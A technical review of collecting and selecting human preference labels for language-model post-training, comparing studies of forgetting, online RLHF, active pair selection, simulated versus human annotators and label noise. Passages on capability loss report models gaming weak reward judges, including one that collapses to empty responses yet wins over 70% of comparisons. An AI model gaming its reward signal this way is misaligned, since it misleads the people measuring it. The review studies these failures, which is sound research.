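
Training a model for one purpose can damage skills it already had. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own responses, does less of this damage than SFT. Both studies used automatic rewards for correct answers rather than preference labels.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with mathematics and safety. SFT on a larger model's answers lowered these scores, and so did SFT on correct answers written by the starting model itself. Reinforcement learning caused no noticeable drop. SFT caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, so responses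 need refreshing from time to time, but not at every step.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the old skills. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model π had moved from the starting model π₀ on the new task's prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

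KL(π₀‖π) = average of log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) over responses y written by π₀

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π makes the starting model's usual responses less likely. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. A team can calculate it without knowing which old skills are at risk.

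Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning shifts probability among responses the model already gives, whereas SFT can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever write. The learning algorithm seems to matter less. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions.

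It is unclear how far this applies to preference training. In the chat experiment of Kim and colleagues, neither on-policy nor fixed-data DPO lowered the model's starting score on any of six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The fixed-data model scored slightly higher than the on-policy model on three of them, including a science test (65.6% against 64.5%). DPO penalizes movement away from the reference model, which may already prevent most forgetting. The risk of forgetting is therefore a weak reason to pay for on-policy preference labels, but a good reason to be careful with SFT on another model's answers.

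### How labels age, and how to divide 5,000 of them

Old labels remain true but can become less informative as the model changes. For example, once the model has stopped giving a wrong dosage, annotators' preference for the correct one provides little information about the choices the model now faces.

Tang and colleagues observed this ageing in two ways. Their smaller preference model became less accurate as the trained model's responses moved away from those the preference model had learned from. Models trained offline also ranked the old pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, yet wrote worse responses than models trained online, which ranked the same pairs no better than chance. More training on old pairs can therefore improve a model's ranking without improving its responses.

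None of these studies compared collecting a fixed number of human labels in one round with collecting them over several, but the earlier example of a model that rarely cites sources shows how much the choice can matter. When 1% of responses cite a source, only about 20 in 1,000 pairs contain one response that does and one that doesn't, so 5,000 labels collected in one round include about 100 useful comparisons. Suppose the team instead labels 1,000 pairs at a time, and the share of responses with a source rises to 20% after the first round and 50% after the second, then stays there. The five rounds contain 20, 320, 500, 500 and 500 useful comparisons, or 1,840 in total. At $1.30 each, the labels cost $6,500 either way.

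The gain from using several rounds depends on how rare the good behaviour is at first. If the model already cites sources in 30% of its responses, a single round of 5,000 comparisons contains 2,100 useful ones. Splitting the same 5,000 into more rounds could not raise that above 2,500, so one round is nearly as good and much simpler to organize.

Rounds can also be too small. If people prefer a response with a source 73% of the time, the majority among 20 useful pairs favours sources about 98% of the time. A round of 200 labels contains about four useful pairs, and the majority favours sources in only 70% of such rounds. Most of the rest are ties, but in about 6% of these small rounds the model learns to cite less, which makes the next round even less informative. Five rounds of 1,000 labels are a reasonable compromise for rare behaviour, especially since light shuffling did no harm in the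 experiments of Tang and colleagues. Each round adds a pause for retraining, so a team whose annotators cannot wait may prefer two or three rounds.

### Letting a model label the later rounds

A team can avoid the pauses by training a reward model on its first human labels and using it to label everything afterwards, as in the online training of Tang and colleagues. A judge model can also label the responses, using written instructions instead of training. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to prefer shorter summaries, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. The model would pick up any unintended preference of the judge just as easily.

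The main risk is over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while people's opinion of the responses falls. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how many fresh expert labels are needed to prevent this. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points on a 100-point scale, but the expert had to grade about 150,000 stories. When an untrained copy of Qwen graded the stories instead, they improved briefly and then got worse, and the largest improvement was only 8% of that gain.

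The researchers then trained the grader to imitate the expert's written assessments, using 3,000 graded stories at the start and 1,500 new ones after every 500 training steps. This achieved about 80% of the full gain with up to 20 times fewer expert grades (roughly 7,500). A grader that learned only the expert's numerical scores did much worse, although it had several times as much data. After each update it agreed with the expert again, but within 200 steps the stories were getting worse again. Written explanations made the grader more robust, and in a further test they worked just as well without the scores.

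The researchers ran each method only once or twice. The expert was a model, which was probably more consistent than a group of people would be. Hiring people to do its grading would be expensive. If reading a 1,000-word story and explaining a verdict took 15 minutes at $20 an hour, 7,500 assessments would cost $37,500.

A team with 5,000 ordinary comparisons can still copy one precaution from Ye and Benton, who in some experiments had the expert grade 100 fresh responses after every 50 steps because they found over-optimization difficult to reverse. Asking people to compare 100 new responses with the previous version's would cost $130. This check would reliably detect a fall to a 35% win rate but could easily miss a fall to 45%, so a team that relies on a reward model for many rounds also needs larger checks.

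## Simulated tests of active selection

Researchers who train a model on its own responses must still choose which ones annotators should compare. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs, and a small budget usually pays for labeling only one of them. Comparing a selection rule with a random baseline requires a separate set of labels for each, so most studies use simulated annotators.

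Current selection rules build on work from 2024, including Active Preference Learning, which selects data for DPO, and BAL-PM, which selects data for a reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists these and other early methods. Three studies from 2026 had conflicting results on whether such rules save labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined selection with online training and needed less than a tenth as many labels as offline RLHF. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit over random selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a six- to twelvefold saving, but only for rules that select response pairs with a wide quality gap.

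| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Gemma 9B | Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
| Training | Reward model and reinforcement learning, updated online | Online DPO | Mainly DPO on a finished dataset |
| Candidate responses | 16 from the current model | Several from the current model | One from each of 30 models |
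| Simulated annotator | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | Qwen3-235B |
| Main baseline | Offline RLHF | Random pairs | Random pairs |
| Measure | Win rate, judged by the annotator | Win rate, judged by the annotator, and seven benchmarks | Four benchmarks, and a separate test of reward models |

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

An ensemble can distinguish a pair of responses that are nearly equal in quality from a pair that the reward model has too little training data to judge. It consists of several scoring networks trained on the same labels but from different random starting weights. The networks agree where the labels provide enough information and tend to differ where they don't.

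Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small scoring networks to one shared language model, which added well under 5% to its size. Each combines a part that learns from the labels with a part whose random weights never change, which helps to preserve disagreement where data is scarce. For every pair among the 16 responses, network z predicts a probability p_z that the first response wins. The rule selects the pair for which these predictions vary most:

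selected pair = argmax Var_z[ p_z(Y preferred to Y′) ]

The variance is zero when all 100 networks agree, even if they all predict 50%. One of the paper's example prompts is a request to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The response pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The online method

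The full method repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The ensemble picks one pair per prompt, and the simulated annotator labels it.
3. The reward model and the ensemble learn from the 64 new labels.
4. The language model learns from the updated reward model, and the next batch begins.

In the fourth step, training raises or lowers the probability of a response Y according to the signal

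p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives the better response a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.20 for the better response and −0.20 for the worse one. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they are +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, the win rate collapsed after a certain number of batches. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge. A further penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its recent versions.

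The simulated annotator was a reward model trained on real human preferences. It scored both responses, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew the label at random with that probability, so the labels were noisy, as human labels are. The researchers trained on up to 200,000 prompts and used 1,000 others to measure win rates against the Gemma model before any preference training.

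The method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. At $1.30 per comparison, that reduces the labeling cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000.

### The share due to selection

The tenfold figure compares two methods that differ in more than selection. Asghari and colleagues tested four:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the initial model and then trains once.
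- Periodic RLHF generates responses from an updated model after every 25,600 labels.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels and labels a random pair among the 16 responses.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but labels the pair with the most disagreement.

Only the comparison between the last two methods isolates the effect of selection. These methods also use different scoring networks, but the researchers found that the more complex kind did not improve the other methods. Selection improved the win rate, and the researchers conclude that online training and selection each bring large gains, but they report how many times fewer labels are needed only for the two combined. These reductions multiply, so if online training alone needed a quarter of the labels, selection would account for a further factor of 2.5. The researchers put the gains in earlier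 work on active exploration at two- to fivefold.

A small team would also find this schedule hard to follow. Labelling 20,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, with an update after each. The periodic method is easier to organize, but below 25,600 labels it is identical to the offline one, so the study doesn't test a few thousand labels collected over a handful of rounds. Other researchers can't easily run that test with the same method, because the prompts are internal to Google and the paper deliberately omits some details needed to reproduce it.

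### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels would be worth a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. They reached this number by fitting a curve to the win rates of each method and extending it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. At n = a, the win rate is 50%, the same as for two equal models. The larger b is, the faster the share of lost comparisons falls as labels are added.

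The efficiency gain G is the number of labels offline RLHF needs for a given win rate, divided by the number the online method needs. Setting the two curves equal gives

G(n) = constant × n^(ρ − 1), where ρ = b_online / b_offline

Going from 20,000 to a million labels multiplies n by 50, while the projected gain grows by a factor of 100, from 10 to 1,000. So 50^(ρ − 1) must equal 100, which makes ρ about 2.2. The projection therefore assumes that the online method's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline one, and that this ratio holds far beyond the data.

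Small errors in the ratio greatly change the projected gain. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 2.0 raises it to 500 at a million labels, while a ratio of 1.8 raises it to about 230. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the online curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF instead levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would have no meaning.

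The same calculation also applies to smaller budgets, which matter more here. With the rounded figures of 10 and 1,000, the gain is about twofold at 5,000 labels and disappears at about 2,800. These values are rough, because a two-constant curve may fit poorly at small budgets, but they suggest that a team with a few thousand labels is unlikely to get a tenfold saving.

### Random selection in online DPO

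Oh and colleagues tested a rule adapted from Active Preference Learning. It first ranks prompts by an estimate of entropy, using M responses y₁ to y_M from the current model:

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σ log π(y_m | x)

The value is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. It also tends to be high for prompts with long answers, because the probability of a long text is the product of many token probabilities. The rule then takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward from the highest-ranked prompts. The implicit reward is β log(π/π₀), which DPO uses in place of a reward model's score.

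The researchers trained models for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples for each. Every model went through SFT and then 625 steps of online DPO, with three random seeds per setting. The judge that labelled the pairs also compared each finished model with its SFT version to produce a win rate. The researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

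The study covers 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. The table shows eight of the 27.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
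| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
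| General, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B was no better after active selection than it was after SFT. This is stronger evidence against the selection rule than a finding of no difference would be. But Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and they note that rules based on diversity might do better.

They also object to the computing time. One cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection, about 20 times as long. This would add little to the budget of a team that pays human annotators. Even if each of the 625 steps were a separate cycle, the extra time would come to 30 hours on one processor. At an assumed $4 an hour, that is $120, less than the price of 100 human comparisons. A rule that saved even 1% of 10,000 labels would have paid for itself, but this one did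 not reliably save any.

### Capability loss under weak judges

The same experiments show how misleading a win rate can be when the training judge also does the evaluation. The researchers included DeBERTa, a small, older reward model, as a deliberately weak judge. After random selection in the harmlessness task, DeBERTa preferred the trained Qwen3-1.7B to the SFT version about 98% of the time, although the trained model's benchmark accuracy had fallen by more than five points. Some Llama-3.2-3B responses were no longer related to the prompt; for example, when asked what naphthalene does, the model replied with a remark about a rigged election.

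In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety, the responses gradually disappeared:

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses in a sample of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 |

By the end, Beaver rated this model above the SFT version in more than 70% of comparisons, possibly because an empty response can't contain anything harmful.

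Active selection prevented such collapses for Gemma-2B in the harmlessness task. Under random selection, the model lost about 10 benchmark points on average with Beaver and 12 with DeBERTa, but it lost almost none under active selection. The results varied widely between seeds, and the Beaver figures are consistent with one run losing nearly 30 points and the other two almost none. With only three seeds, the apparent benefit of active selection could be due to chance.

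It also did not extend to other settings. On general instructions with DeBERTa, active selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1. Even with a strong judge, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than nine points on average on general instructions under both active and random selection. Testing on a few benchmarks with known answers would reveal losses this large without new human labels.

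Asghari and colleagues also used one simulator for both labelling and evaluation, and they reported no benchmark scores. Their simulator is much stronger than DeBERTa, and they used it for both methods in the tenfold comparison, so the gain is probably real. However, a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster may also learn its mistakes faster. The tenfold saving is in the number of labels needed to score well with the simulator, and it may be smaller with people.

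### Selecting for a wide gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests selection with a far more varied set of candidates. Thirty open models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer a prompt. An ensemble of 20 scoring networks then estimates every response's reward r and its uncertainty s, and takes r − βs and r + βs as the lower and upper limits of the plausible range. The selection rules use these ranges differently:

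- InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest plausible range.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random value from each response's range and takes the highest, then draws again until a different response comes out on top.
- MaxMinLCB picks the response that does best in its worst plausible comparison, and then its most dangerous rival.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random values twice. It takes the highest response from the first draw and the lowest from the second.
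- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible, which is the upper limit of one response minus the lower limit of the other.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. A's reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5, B's between −1 and 3, and C's between −1.5 and −0.5. InfoMax picks A and B, because A's chance of beating B could be anywhere from 18% to 97%. DTS and MaxMinLCB pick the same pair, since only A and B could be the best. DeltaUCB picks B and C, whose gap could be as large as 4.5. DRTS usually picks A and C.

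A judge model, Qwen3-235B, scored the two selected responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average became the preferred response. The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset of about 60,000 pairs with DPO and averaged its scores on grade-school maths, checkable instructions, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained reward models on the same pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks out good responses. The last two columns of the table give the improvement in points.

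| Selection rule | Mean score, preferred response | Mean score, rejected response | Model after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no labels | 4.5 | 2.9 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

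With DPO, the rules that select for uncertainty or low regret all did worse than random selection. DTS and MaxMinLCB selected excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good. InfoMax mostly selected responses from smaller, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore uncertain, so even its preferred responses were mediocre. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a good preferred response with a poor rejected one, a combination that also did better in the controlled DPO experiments.

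A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. At $1.30 per pair, the selected pairs would cost $6,500 to $13,000 and the random pairs $78,000. Reward models benefited less, since they needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

Style does not explain all of the large lead over random selection. AlpacaEval 2 contributes most of the improvement, but without it DRTS still gains an average of 8.3 points on the other three benchmarks, against 3.6 for random selection. The scores in the table somewhat overstate the gains. Over five repeated runs, DRTS averaged +11.4 and DeltaUCB +10.1. The researchers also tuned the active rules' settings on the results after training, whereas random selection has no settings to tune. These advantages are small compared with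 a lead of six or seven points, and the lead held on three other prompt collections.

A change of training method made much more difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO:

| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +4.6 | +12.7 | +12.0 |
| IPO | +12.3 | +15.8 | +12.6 |
| SimPO | +16.6 | +18.1 | +17.5 |

With SimPO, DRTS led random selection by only 1.5 points, about the usual variation between SimPO runs. SimPO with random pairs also produced a better model than DPO did with any actively selected dataset. Random selection needed a large dataset to reach these scores, though, so the active rules still saved labels. When InfoMax was combined with IPO, the model's maths accuracy fell from 75.8% to almost zero.

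### Why the results differ

Model size does not explain the disagreement. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found large gains at 8 billion parameters, while Oh and colleagues found none at 7 billion. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have learned so much in pretraining that any sample of their responses is informative enough. But the Tülu model is also modern, and selection helped it considerably under DPO.

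The candidate pool is a better explanation. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS improved the trained model by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the full pool. The improvement was 7.3 points with the 15 smallest models and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. A rule that favors wide gaps in quality can't find them if every candidate is good. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from the model in training, where the differences are probably smaller still.

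Their measure of the gap may also have been poor. They used the implicit reward, which is zero for every response at the start of training and so gives the rule no basis for selection. Later, a large difference means training has already moved the model a long way towards one response. If the judge agrees with that ranking, DPO has little left to correct. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead built its ensemble on a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, so part of its saving depends on labels that somebody else had paid for.

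A narrow pool does not rule out a gain, since Asghari and colleagues also sampled from a single model and still saw one. However, they used the labels differently, to train a reward model that then scored many further responses. When they instead updated the language model directly from the labels, the results were not competitive with their online method.

### Do uncertain pairs suit reward models and wide gaps suit DPO?

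A reward model may gain most from pairs on which its predictions are uncertain, and DPO from pairs with a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. This would reconcile most of these results, but none of the three studies was designed to test it.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, an ensemble selects uncertain pairs for the annotator to label, but the language model learns partly from a different set of pairs, made up of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. The reward model supplies the signal for these pairs, so nobody has to label them.

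The evidence from *ActiveUltraFeedback* is less favourable. Reward models trained on InfoMax's selections scored 1.9 to 3.1 points higher than those trained on random selections for three of four prompt collections, but 5.4 points lower for the fourth. DRTS beat InfoMax on all four. Wide gaps therefore seem to help reward-model training as well as DPO, at least on RewardBench 2. That benchmark may not be the right test, because a reward model in online training mainly has to rank responses from one model.

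Other experiments show that informative pairs can help DPO directly. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, proved upper and lower limits on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best one. Both limits are proportional to

(1/n) · tr( I Σ⁻¹ )

where n is the number of labels, Σ describes how much the chosen pairs differ in each direction of the feature space, and I describes how strongly each direction affects the model's responses. To make this quantity small, a team should choose pairs that differ in the directions that matter most. The calculation needs no labels, so the team can choose all its pairs in advance and send them out in one batch.

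Han and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-2-large, an old model, which they trained to write positive film reviews with 175 labels. They generated eight responses per prompt and compared the pair chosen by the rule with an arbitrary pair. Training on the rule's pairs gave higher rewards for the same amount of change in the model. The rule also improved win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of conversations, but with at least 80,400 labels. In simulations with 12 features, it left a gap 58–61% smaller than a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. The rule selects responses that differ in useful ways, without estimating which is better or how uncertain the ranking is, so these results support choosing informative pairs but not pairs that are close in quality.

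The most relevant later test is Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*. They used ensemble disagreement with online DPO, the setting in which Oh and colleagues had found no benefit. For each prompt, the current model writes 20 responses, and every member of the ensemble votes for its favourite. If a share p_j of the members votes for response j, the disagreement is

VE = −Σ p_j log p_j

The disagreement value is zero if all members of the ensemble choose the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. An automatic threshold divides each batch of prompts into those with high disagreement and those with low disagreement. The annotator labels one pair of responses for each high-disagreement prompt. For each of the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about.

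The method also discards pairs for which the individual ensemble members predict a close result, roughly a win probability between 29% and 71%. It keeps a pair if half the members predict 95% and half predict 5%, but discards it if all predict 50%, because its label would then be mostly noise.

With up to 30,000 labels from a simulated annotator, AERO achieved higher win rates than both online DPO without active selection and SEA, a 2024 method that explores with an ensemble. These results come from models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The researchers also checked the method on an 8-billion-parameter model, with one seed. They measured win rates with the same reward model that supplied the labels, but they also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 with an outside judge and describe those results as competitive. AERO also trains on pairs labeled by its own ensemble,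 so some of the saving in annotator labels comes from these extra pairs rather than from better selection.

Together, these results favour the narrower interpretation that DPO can learn from pairs an ensemble disagrees about, provided the two responses really differ in quality. Pairs of nearly equal responses seem to hurt it, whether or not a selection rule classifies them as informative.

Even this could have a simpler explanation, because a disagreement rule may pick longer responses or harder prompts, which might improve training for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a test of this with control groups matched for length, initial reward and the size of the training updates, but its pilot includes only the random comparison. The three main studies did not use such matched controls either.

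### Which pairs need a person

If a rule selects pairs with a wide gap, an existing model can often predict the label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the best DPO result came from a dataset without any labels, which applied delta learning by always treating Qwen3 32B's response as better than Qwen3 0.6B's. It beat DRTS by a point on average, mostly because of AlpacaEval 2, and also led it on all three of the other prompt collections. Much of the saving attributed to active selection may therefore come from constructing good pairs rather than from asking the annotator better questions.

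The label-free dataset worked poorly for training reward models and lost its advantage with IPO and SimPO. Preferences that model size does not reflect, such as a preference for a particular tone, still require human labels.

For a team that needs such labels, a sensible starting point is to divide the work as AERO does, with an automatic scorer labelling the obvious pairs and people labelling those where its predictions conflict. A similar approach worked for reasoning problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The model trains on its own most common answer to each problem, with correct answers bought for 20% of the problems. Without any correct answers, the model reinforced its own mistakes until its accuracy collapsed.

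The researchers measured the value of a correct answer by how much it would change the training signal. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in three of four attempts and the right one in the fourth. Training on the majority answer would reward the three mistakes and penalize the correct attempt. Training on the right answer instead reverses every signal, a change of size 4 on their measure. If all four attempts are wrong but three agree, the right answer only cancels the signals, and the change is 2. If the majority is right, the change is zero. In a preliminary test, the researchers used the known answers to select the problems with the largest changes. This method gave the best results, while training still collapsed with random selection and the other rules tested.

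A team can't calculate this value before paying for the answer, so the researchers trained small classifiers to predict it. With these, the method consistently improved on training without correct answers and came much closer to the results of training with all of them. Their problems have checkable answers, unlike most human preferences, but the same kind of mistake can occur when an ensemble labels pairs for DPO. If all its members make the same error, they will agree, and the pair will never reach a person. Sending people a small random sample of the pairs the ensemble agrees on would catch some of these errors.

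At the smallest budgets, actively selecting pairs may not help. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) used 20 preference pairs to write a set of principles for a model's prompt, without training the model. Random pairs gave a higher average win rate (69.8%) than pairs chosen for a large gap between the responses, a small gap, or the quality of the preferred response.

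## Studies with real annotators and the record of released models

In most experiments on active selection, a model supplied the labels. The results are useful to a team with paid annotators only if the methods also work with human labels. People are less consistent than a single judge model, and they may want different things.

### Do simulated gains carry over to people?

In the most direct test, *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same training methods with simulated and with human labels. They started from LLaMA 7B after SFT on 10,000 demonstrations and collected labels for 10,000 pairs of its responses. They gave 34 crowd workers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time.

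The simulated annotator was a pool of 13 combinations of models and prompts. It agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person did so on 66%. For training, the researchers reversed a random 25% of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency. The table gives win rates against DaVinci003.

| Method | Simulated labels and judge | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
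| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses, chosen by a reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| SFT on responses chosen by a reward model | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two pipelines (1 means an identical order). That figure covers eleven models, including GPT-4 and the LLaMA base model, which almost any judge would rank at opposite ends. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94, because the two models trained only on demonstrations swap places.

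The ranking of methods carried over from simulation to human annotators better than the size of their gains did. PPO improved on the starting model by 10 or 11 points in both settings. SFT on responses chosen by a reward model gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error. A claim that a method needs one-sixth as many labels depends on the size of its gain, so this test supports it less than a claim that one method beats another.

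A model trained on simulated labels may not improve at all when people judge its output. In human evaluation, the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting model. The win rate was 50% with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise, and 55% with human labels. Several studies of active selection measured success with the same simulated annotator that had supplied the labels, so their gains could also shrink under human evaluation.

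Clean simulated labels can also hide over-optimization. With human labels and with the noisy pool, win rates eventually fell as the reward model's scores rose during training. They didn't fall with GPT-4's more consistent labels. A team that used that simulation to choose its training length would therefore have trained for too long.

Dubois and colleagues compared training methods, not rules for selecting pairs, and all their models started from LLaMA 7B. The three main studies of active selection from 2026 did not repeat their own comparisons with human labels. Noise could matter more for active selection, because a rule that selects close pairs sends annotators the pairs that people label least consistently. Reversing a fixed 25% of labels does not reproduce this pattern, but the simulator of Asghari and colleagues did.

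### How noisy human labels are

According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. The agreement figures from *AlpacaFarm* suggest a similar rate. If annotators make mistakes independently and each picks the better response 74% of the time, one annotator will agree with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs.

Much of the disagreement is over near-ties. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs and could call the responses equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other preferred one response.

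Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, but some inconsistency skews the results in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. This changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that some annotators answer questions on which they have no real opinion. Collecting more labels from the same people would not correct this.

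### One label on many pairs or three on fewer

Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time and mistakes are independent. The majority of three annotators is then right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

The improvement from 75% to 84% triples the price of a pair. A team with 3,000 labels could use them in these ways:

| Use of 3,000 labels | Pairs kept | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
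| One label per pair | 3,000 | 2,250 | 750 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 844 | 156 |
| Three labels, unanimous pairs only | 438 | 422 | 16 |

For training, labeling many pairs once each is usually better than labeling fewer pairs several times. A model that learns a general preference from many pairs can average out some of the errors, and right labels outnumber wrong ones by 1,500 in the first row but by only 688 in the second. Extra pairs cost little when a model writes the responses.

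Several labels per pair make more sense when each error does lasting damage, as in a test set, or when pairs are scarce. A clinic with only 1,000 real patient questions cannot spread 3,000 labels over 3,000 prompts. It can save money by asking two people first and a third only when they disagree. This gives the same 84% accuracy as always asking three people, with an average of 2.4 labels per pair.

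Majority voting makes a shared bias worse. If 60% of annotators choose a long answer over a better short one, a majority vote of three annotators will choose it 65% of the time. Such a bias is plausible, since both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer responses.

### The HelpSteer datasets

Since their second version, NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have used at least three annotators for nearly every pair of responses, which is more expensive. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. The annotators rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts for helpfulness and four other qualities. Two more annotators joined whenever the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, which brought the average number of annotators to 3.41.

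The 10,681 pairs in HelpSteer2 therefore took about 36,000 readings, which would cost $47,000 at $1.30 each. Quality control added to that cost. At least two people reviewed each annotation, the vendor removed the work of unreliable annotators, and about half of all annotations never reached the final dataset. A small team copying HelpSteer2 would need to budget for the number of readings rather than the number of pairs.

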